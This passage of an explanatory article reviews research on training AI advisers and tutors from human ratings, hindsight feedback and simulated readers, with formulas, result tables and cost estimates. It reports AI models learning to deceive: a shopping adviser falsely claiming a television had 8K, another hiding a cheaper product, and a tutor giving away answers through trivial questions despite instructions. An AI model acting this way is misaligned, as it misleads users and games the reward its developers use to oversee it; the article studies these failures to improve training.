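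It is harder to tell whether the task made people better judges. In the first experiment, the correlation between belief and knowledge was 0.36 with the task and 0.21 without it. With about 90 people per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Some of the drop in belief could also be due to a slight change in the questionnaire between the two ratings, because questions about the video no longer applied after the task.

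Having raters use each response before judging it helps them compare responses only if it lowers ratings more for the response that taught less. If a general loss of confidence lowered every rating by 0.3 points, A would still beat B by the same margin. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer used a single video, so their experiments can't show whether the task would lower ratings more for the response that taught less.

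### Rating a response after seeing the outcome

Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing what followed from acting on a response. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way to train models on it, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from a distinction between two ways of valuing advice:

foresight value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability the user gives the outcome after the conversation × its value)

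hindsight value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability according to a simulator that has not seen the conversation × its value)

An adviser can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by getting the user to make a better decision.

In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Television A costs $1,860 and has 8K, B costs $1,010 and its resolution is unspecified, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a television without 8K is worth −1. Buying one with 8K is worth the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price paid. C is therefore worth 1, and A is worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

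An adviser trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. Suppose the customer was 95% sure that B had 8K, and a simulator without access to the conversation gave a probability of 20% (both figures are invented). The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, and the customer also expects to pay $428 less than for C. The hindsight value is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60. An adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

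### Training the shopping adviser

The researchers trained the advisers in five steps:

1. They generated three products with prices and eight features each. The adviser could see all the features but the customer could not.
2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer with one essential requirement and asked the adviser for help.
3. The simulated customer bought one of the products or nothing.
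4. For immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared conversations from two stores and picked the more satisfying one. For hindsight feedback, it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.
5. The researchers trained the adviser on 10,000 of these comparisons.

In the main version of step 4, called partial hindsight, customers learned only whether the product they bought met their requirement. The table shows results for a small adviser, Llama-2-7B, trained with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. True utility is the value of the purchase under the rules above. True utility and satisfaction are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

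| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. They ended up very satisfied, but would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility, although a utility of 0.18 is far from the maximum of 1.

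The benefit also carried over to other tasks. The researchers trained another small model, Llama-3-8B, only on shopping and then gave it a set of tests for made-up information. Its average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

### The adviser with human customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with an adviser, a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the adviser, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

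| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two advisers almost equally. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the adviser that led to much better purchases.

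Ratings that people gave before seeing the outcome correlated significantly with true utility only for the adviser trained with hindsight. This may be because people can judge advice reasonably well on the spot when the adviser tells them the truth.

The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with responses written in advance. A hundred people used each adviser, but they saw the same ten sets of responses, and the statistical tests treated every person as independent. The gap in true utility is large, so the result probably holds for these scenarios, but it is less certain how far it extends to others.

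### Simulated raters and simulated outcomes

No human rater took part in the training. To check the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's choice of the better store matched the majority's in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%. The advisers were also small models that are now old. A stronger model might give better advice under either kind of feedback, or it might mislead people more skillfully under immediate feedback.

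The simulated outcomes don't seem to need to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small adviser model itself to simulate them, PPO training still produced a true utility of 0.12. They argue that the simulator's errors do little harm because the adviser can't influence them. But an adviser could still learn to exploit a consistent error. For example, if the simulated people remembered everything in a numbered list, unlike real people, training would favor numbered lists.

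Partial hindsight also lets the adviser hide information. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an adviser trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that it met the requirement, but would never have learned about the cheaper machine. The purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81, by the researchers' formula.

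The outcome of an explanation is even harder to simulate, because it is what readers can do later, which can't be looked up in a product list. Simulating it would require a good model of how people learn and forget. A developer could instead use real outcomes by having raters answer a few questions the next day, showing them their marks and then asking them to rate the response. A rater who felt sure they had understood the Moon's phases but got one question out of four right would probably think less of the response, although they might also blame themselves or the questions.

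### Instructions, rubrics and experts

The easiest change is to tell raters what to look for. Instructions could ask which response would leave a beginner better able to answer questions the next day, rather than which response is better. This might help, because people accounted for forgetting when predicting their own memory if the question mentioned it. But there is little evidence that instructions reduce style bias in ratings of AI responses, and telling people to ignore how easy something is to process has only partly worked in memory experiments.

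A rubric spells out what each score means, but it can't supply evidence that the rater lacks. Liang and colleagues gave their simulated customers a satisfaction rubric that reserved the top score for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, while the bottom score covered misleading or incorrect information. The advisers trained on immediate feedback still received nearly perfect ratings, because the customers couldn't know which claims were false. Rubrics also don't stop a general impression from affecting specific judgments, as happened when Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more factual errors in responses that sounded authoritative.

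Memory research suggests that training raters with feedback may do little to improve their judgments. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* describes such illusions as very difficult to correct, with only small improvements even when a method works. In two of its experiments, showing people what they had predicted for each item and whether they had recalled it did not by itself correct their mistaken beliefs. Raters of AI responses normally get even less feedback, because nobody tells them what readers learned from the responses.

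Experts are better at spotting false claims because judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. Fraundorf and colleagues make this point about self-assessment, and it explains why beginners have trouble checking an explanation. In Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's first experiment, among people who scored in the lower half on the test, the belief that they understood had no detectable correlation with their knowledge. In the upper half, the correlations were close to 0.3, just short of statistical significance. Part of this pattern could come from an imprecise test, since people who score badly through bad luck will look overconfident.

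But experts, like the people tapping out songs, may misjudge what novices need. An astronomer reading response A may fill in the missing geometry without noticing. Teaching experience may not solve this. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a survey in which even college instructors often had inaccurate beliefs about how people learn. A developer could therefore have experts check the facts and use evidence from novices to judge how well a response teaches.

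### Costs and loopholes

The table assumes that raters earn 25 cents a minute and spend three minutes on an ordinary comparison, so each comparison costs 75 cents. The hindsight figure is what Liang and colleagues paid each participant for a session of about five minutes. The other times and the experts' wage of $60 an hour are guesses.

| Change | Cost per judgment | What it could correct | What a response could still exploit |
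|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, with the response out of view | About $1, plus the cost of raters who don't return | The feeling of ease while reading | Being memorable without being correct or useful |
| Using the response first | About $2 with a five-minute task, $8 with a 30-minute one | Untested confidence in one's understanding | Preparing readers only for the task they will get |
| Seeing the outcome | $1.10 | False expectations about what will follow | Whatever the outcome does not reveal |
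| Instructions or a rubric | About 75 cents | Misunderstanding what to judge | Errors raters can't see and cues they can't ignore |
| Expert raters | About $3 | False claims | Gaps that an expert fills in without noticing |

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether any of these changes makes ratings better predict what people learn from AI responses. The research on hindsight feedback comes closest, since real people used AI advice and researchers measured the results, but those results were purchases rather than learning. The evidence for waiting comes from word pairs and short texts, and the best evidence for using a response before rating it comes from texts and a video. The evidence for instructions and training comes mostly from predictions of memory.

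The keyword experiments suggest that having raters wait and having them use the response work best together. A rater could read one response, answer two or three questions about it the next day, see their marks and then rate it. That would correct more than any single change in the table. But the developer would by then have the rater's marks and could use them directly instead of asking for an opinion.

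## Training on what readers learned

A developer who has readers' test scores can use them directly in training. In DPO, the chosen response would be the one whose readers scored higher, so B would replace A as the winner of the Moon comparison. But with only a few readers, the worse response often gets the higher average. Suppose readers of the better response score 5 points higher on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 20. With five readers per response, the better one will have the higher average only about 65% of the time. Developers can make better use of a few scores by combining them with ratings, or they can replace most of the readers with models.

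### Combining ratings, choices and learning

Students' opinions had turned out to be a poor guide to which mnemonic taught them faster, so Balepur and colleagues trained their mnemonic generator, SMART, on opinions and learning together. They assumed that each mnemonic has a hidden effectiveness, θ, between 0 and 1, which influences its ratings, students' choices and the number of turns students need to learn the word. For choices and turns, the link is

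p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α·θ + β)))

where the model estimates α and β separately for each kind of feedback. For turns, p is the chance that a student gets the word right on any one attempt, so the chance of needing exactly t turns is (1 − p)^(t−1) × p. For choices, the chances of a vote for A, a vote for B and a tie are in proportion to A's p, B's p and a constant, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with room for ties. A similar formula covers the ratings from 1 to 5.

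The model starts with every value of θ equally likely and updates its estimate to fit the feedback. Suppose a good mnemonic gives students a 60% chance of success on each attempt and a weak one gives them 40%. The probability that a student needs three attempts is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if the mnemonic is good and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is weak. This result is 1.5 times as likely with a weak mnemonic, so the estimate of θ falls a little. A low rating would usually lower it further.

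The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 889 user-submitted mnemonics from a website. They then applied DPO, treating the mnemonic with the higher combined score, θ, as the chosen one in each pair. Students' choices alone gave 348 usable pairs. Using the combined score added 117 pairs in which the choices had tied and 12 with no choices. GPT-4 then compared mnemonics from different versions of the generator for 500 new words.

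| Comparison | First version wins | Tie | Second version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO, against before | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| Combined score on all pairs, against choices only | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| Combined score on pairs with a clear choice, against choices only | 19% | 60% | 21% |

Training on the combined score helped only when the score supplied extra pairs. On the same pairs, it did no better than training on students' choices. Two experts rated mnemonics for 50 words and found SMART's about as good as those from GPT-4, which costs more to run, but they rated a professional writer's mnemonics higher than either model's.

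None of these comparisons measured learning. The researchers chose GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with users' choices 80% of the time, so its judgments predicted opinions. The combined score may also have mostly reflected opinion, since it differed from students' choice of winner in 20% of pairs, whereas learning results differed from them in 59%. When two of three kinds of feedback tend to agree, a single hidden score tends to follow those two.

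Balepur and colleagues kept the opinions on purpose. They considered being liked and being effective equally valuable, and they warn that training on outcomes alone can do harm. In their example, a model that writes news and learns from clicks could spread misinformation.

### An explanation's value to another model

Models can take tests far more cheaply than people can. A simulated reader is a model that stands in for a human learner, and Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used one to measure what explanations are worth. They trained a student model to predict another model's decisions, once with explanations of those decisions and once without, and then tested it on new cases:

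value of the explanations = accuracy after training with them − accuracy after training without them

This is nearly the same formula as the explanatory effect for human learners. The explanations here were highlighted words, not prose. The student model was tested without them, because an explanation can give away the answer without explaining anything. For example, highlighting the first word of every positive film review and the second word of every negative one would reveal which reviews were positive.

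In one test, human experts highlighted the passages that showed whether a film review was positive. A student model trained on 600 reviews was 75.5% accurate without the highlights and 81.5% accurate when they guided its attention. When the model instead had to learn to reproduce the highlights as a second task, its accuracy was 75.2%. The benefit of the same highlights therefore ranged from 6 points to none depending on how the model learned from them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single simulated reader to represent people.

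### Rewarding a correct next answer

Pruthi and colleagues used their measure to evaluate explanations. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, put a simulated reader into the reward. They collected several possible replies for each point in a mathematics tutoring dialogue and scored each one:

score = λ × (predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) × (teaching quality)

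A student model made the prediction. GPT-4o judged teaching quality, including whether the reply was accurate, identified the mistake and withheld the final answer. With λ at 0.5, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

The predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the data. Teaching quality was close to GPT-4o's, at 9.37 out of 10 compared with 9.40.

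In one example, a student was struggling to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o explained that the profit was $5 per half dozen and asked for the total, and the student model predicted a 59% chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor instead asked the student to divide $50 by 2, which raised the predicted chance to 84%. Both replies got 10 for teaching quality, so the tutor's combined score was higher, at about 0.92 compared with 0.80. Asking an easier question is often good teaching, but it would raise the score even if the student learned nothing from answering, since almost anyone can halve 50.

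The same student model was used to help choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so a tutor that learned to fit the model's consistent errors would appear to have improved. No real students took part at any stage, since GPT-3.5 played the students in the original dialogues. Two human annotators ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer, but they agreed on the order of any two replies only about 53% of the time.

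### Solving the problem or giving it away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for whole conversations. A simulated reader, Llama 3.1 8B, worked on a mathematics problem with the tutor and then attempted it several times. The reward was

reward = (share of attempts that were correct) − λ × (1 if any AI judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0)

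The judges rejected conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. Suppose the simulated reader always succeeds after being told the answer, but only 60% of the time after good hints. The expected reward is then 1 − λ for telling and 0.6 for hinting, so giving away the answer gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.4.

The results on 500 new problems followed roughly this pattern. The gain is the rise in the share of attempts that were correct.

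| λ | Gain in correct attempts | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away answers, which the judges were there to prevent, despite instructions not to. It sometimes got around the instructions by asking questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student only the last step.

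A penalty can reduce the leaks, but the reward still doesn't measure whether the reader learned anything. The simulated reader attempts the same problem while it can still see the whole conversation, so it may be copying. The researchers acknowledge that measuring learning would require a delayed test on new problems, and suggest this for future work.

Such a test is hard to give to a simulated reader. A language model can quote a text perfectly while the text is in its context, and usually retains nothing once the text is removed, whereas people remember part of what they read. Pruthi and colleagues avoided this problem by training the student model on the explanations, which changed the model itself, but a model trained this way won't necessarily retain the same things people do.

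### Simulated readers who learn too easily

Many simulated readers are ordinary chatbots told to act like students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such chatbots using online dialogues in which real middle school students discussed mathematics problems with human tutors. At each point in a dialogue, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the student's actual message.

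The chatbots simulating students answered correctly too often. When a real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real dialogues did so 5% to 8% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the student's behavior in that dialogue, it reproduced the mistake 19% of the time. Perfect scores are impossible because students are unpredictable, and nobody knows how high a good simulator could score. A tutor trained with simulated students can't learn to correct mistakes they never make.

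Simulated readers can also improve for reasons unrelated to teaching. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes how a simulated student with severe attention problems may become more focused and organized over a conversation because the underlying model's training favored that kind of answer, which would make the tutor seem effective. Familiar subjects like the Moon's phases pose a more basic problem, since any recent chatbot could pass the test without reading either response.

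In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated readers on records of real learners. Their simulated chess players chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 given the player's history. After reading advice about a mistake, the simulated players found the right move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

The second result is less reassuring than the first. The researchers scored the simulated players on whether they found the correct move, not whether they responded as the real player would have. They had no record of how real players responded to the advice, because a language model wrote it afterwards. They wanted students that a tutor could teach, and direct corrections should work most of the time. But a simulated player who learned too easily would have scored higher than a realistic one.

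Yang and colleagues then used simulated players to train a chess tutor. Experienced players rated its advice.

| Training | Advice without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 as the simulated player | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 |

The StudentSim reward also penalized wrong descriptions of the board, and the GPT-5.4 reward did not. That penalty could account for much of the improvement in accuracy. The fall with GPT-5.4 was three pieces of advice out of 74, so it may be due to chance. The experts judged the advice itself, so the study can't show whether anyone's chess improved.

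### Judges with the same blind spots

A developer can have a separate model judge the tutor, but the judge may share the simulated reader's errors. Adak and colleagues list this circularity among the main hazards of simulation. If the simulated reader and the judge both have some knowledge of astronomy, an explanation that skips the geometry will seem clear to both, and the reward and the evaluation score will both rise while beginners learn less.

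Training with one company's models and testing with another's helps a little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with judges from Alibaba's Qwen family and measured leaks with Google's Gemma 3. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and high scores from AI judges failed to predict learning in the trial with faulty circuits, so a fully independent check requires testing people.

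### A tutor tested with a real exam

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test people. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same lectures and the same chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a fixed series of practice problems, ordered from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. The course ended with an in-person written exam, without AI or devices.

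Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those without it. If scores followed bell curves, a random student with the algorithm would outscore a random student without it about 54% of the time. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with the algorithm completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them, which probably explains most of the gain.

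The algorithm changed the order of practice, not the wording of explanations. Its reward was not the exam either. It earned 1 point for choosing the difficulty that the researchers' rule considered right for the student, and lost 0.25 for each level it was off. To apply the rule, it estimated how many serious attempts a student would need at a typical problem:

attempts after a problem = floor + (attempts before − floor) × exp(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

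The floor is the number of attempts the student will eventually need, and difficulty runs from 0 to 3. A student who starts at 5 attempts, with a floor of 2 and a speed of 0.3, would drop to about 4.1 attempts after an easy problem and 3.1 after a hard one. The rule would then recommend an easy problem after the easy one and a hard problem after the hard one.

This simulated reader is very crude, but it seems to have been good enough. One reason may be that the algorithm could only choose among four levels of difficulty, which left it few ways to exploit the simulation's errors. A model that writes explanations would have many more ways to exploit such errors because it can choose any words.

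Chung and colleagues also varied the chatbot's teaching style at random, and found no significant effect on exam scores or engagement. The instructions were fairly similar, since all told the chatbot to be brief and not to give direct answers. But the result agrees with the trial by Asher and colleagues, in which explanations did not reliably beat showing only the correct answer. If wording usually matters less than practice, a reward for learning will differ only slightly between explanations. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 700 readers per group.

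### Crediting a late result to one response

Before the exam, the Taipei students had done about 150 practice problems and talked to the chatbot about many of them. An exam score can't show which of those conversations helped. Suppose a course has 50 topics with one explanation each, the exam weights the topics equally, and a better version of one explanation raises scores on its topic by 5 points. The total score rises by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting that rise would take about 627,000 students per group, compared with 250 for a test on that topic alone.

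Rewarding a whole conversation doesn't identify which sentences in it helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had the tutor hold eight conversations about each problem and compared each conversation's reward with the average for the eight. Every sentence the tutor wrote in a conversation then got the same credit, whether it was the decisive hint or a greeting. Useful sentences should get more credit than others on average, but it takes many conversations for the difference to emerge.

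The tutor study by Scarlatos and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding each tutor reply based on the student's next answer. Adak and colleagues note that frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to exploit, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy. For explanations, testing comprehension of a single response a day later is a reasonable compromise because the test, though delayed, covers only one text.

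Rewarding a model for readers' scores on such a test can lead it to teach only the answers, so the developer should keep some questions out of training. If scores rise on the training questions but not on the others, the model is teaching to the test.

### Cheap ratings with a correction from tests

A developer can't afford to test readers on every response, but doesn't need to. Survey statisticians often take a cheap measurement of everything and an expensive one of a random sample, then use the sample to correct the rest. For explanations, this could work as follows:

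1. Collect one rating for each of 10,000 pairs of responses, spread over 1,250 topics, and train a reward model on the ratings.
2. Choose 100 topics at random, and give delayed comprehension tests on all 800 of their pairs, with five readers per response.
3. In each tested pair, compare the difference in test scores with the difference that the ratings predicted.
4. Estimate how the error in the prediction depends on features such as length or the presence of an exercise.
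5. Add this correction to the reward for every response, tested or not, and train on the result.

The costs below use the earlier figures of 75 cents per rating and $6.25 per tested reader. They also include $60 per topic for an expert to spend an hour writing the questions.

| Item | Mixed scheme | Testing every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | $7,500 | none |
| Readers | $50,000 | $625,000 |
| Test questions | $6,000 | $75,000 |
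| Total | $63,500 | $700,000 |

In the Moon example, ratings gave A a reward advantage of 0.85. Suppose that in the tested pairs, each unit of reward goes with 2 extra points on the test, so the ratings predict that A's readers will score 1.7 points higher than B's. Suppose also that when only one response in a pair had an exercise, its readers scored 8 points higher than the ratings predicted. Only B has an exercise, so the corrected prediction is 1.7 − 8 = −6.3, meaning that A's readers will score 6.3 points lower than B's. The corrected reward underestimates the true gap of 15 points, but it correctly favors B without anyone having tested these two responses.

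The sample needs to be large enough to estimate the 8 points. Suppose 200 of the tested pairs have an exercise in only one response, and the true difference between the two responses varies across pairs by about 8 points for other reasons. The average over these pairs then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is small enough to reliably detect an effect of 3 points. It is usually better to test many pairs roughly than a few precisely. Testing a quarter as many pairs with 20 readers per response would require the same number of readers but reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

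The ratings may contribute little. Like a pretest, they greatly reduce the number of tests needed only if they predict the results well, and a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by at most 4%. If the weak claim is right and ratings barely track learning, nearly all the information about learning will come from the tests and the measured features. Ratings would still be useful for keeping out responses that are rude, dull or offensive, as they were for the mnemonics.

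### When the correction stops working

The correction is based on responses that readers were tested on, but training changes how the model responds. Before training, a model might include an exercise mainly when there is something worth working out. If the reward then adds 8 points for any exercise, the model will learn to include one in every response, even when the question is about a date or a definition. The reward will still add 8 points for each of these exercises, though they might be worth only 1 point or waste the reader's time.

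A developer can check for this by testing again after each round of training. Readers and questions for 200 new pairs, each comparing the trained model with its starting point, would cost about $14,000. If the corrected reward predicts a gain of 6 points and readers gain 2, the developer needs a new correction before training further. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point between tests, which makes a big error less likely but slows improvement.

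The correction can also be wrong from the start. If exercises appear mostly in responses that are more careful in other ways, the 8 points partly measure the effect of that care. To separate the two effects, the developer could delete the exercise from a random half of the responses and change nothing else.

Finally, readers in a study are paid and know that a test is coming, so they may do an exercise that an ordinary user would skip. The correction would then reward responses for including exercises, even though most users would not benefit from them. The developer could check for this by inviting a random sample of ordinary users to take a short test the day after they read a response, without telling them beforehand.
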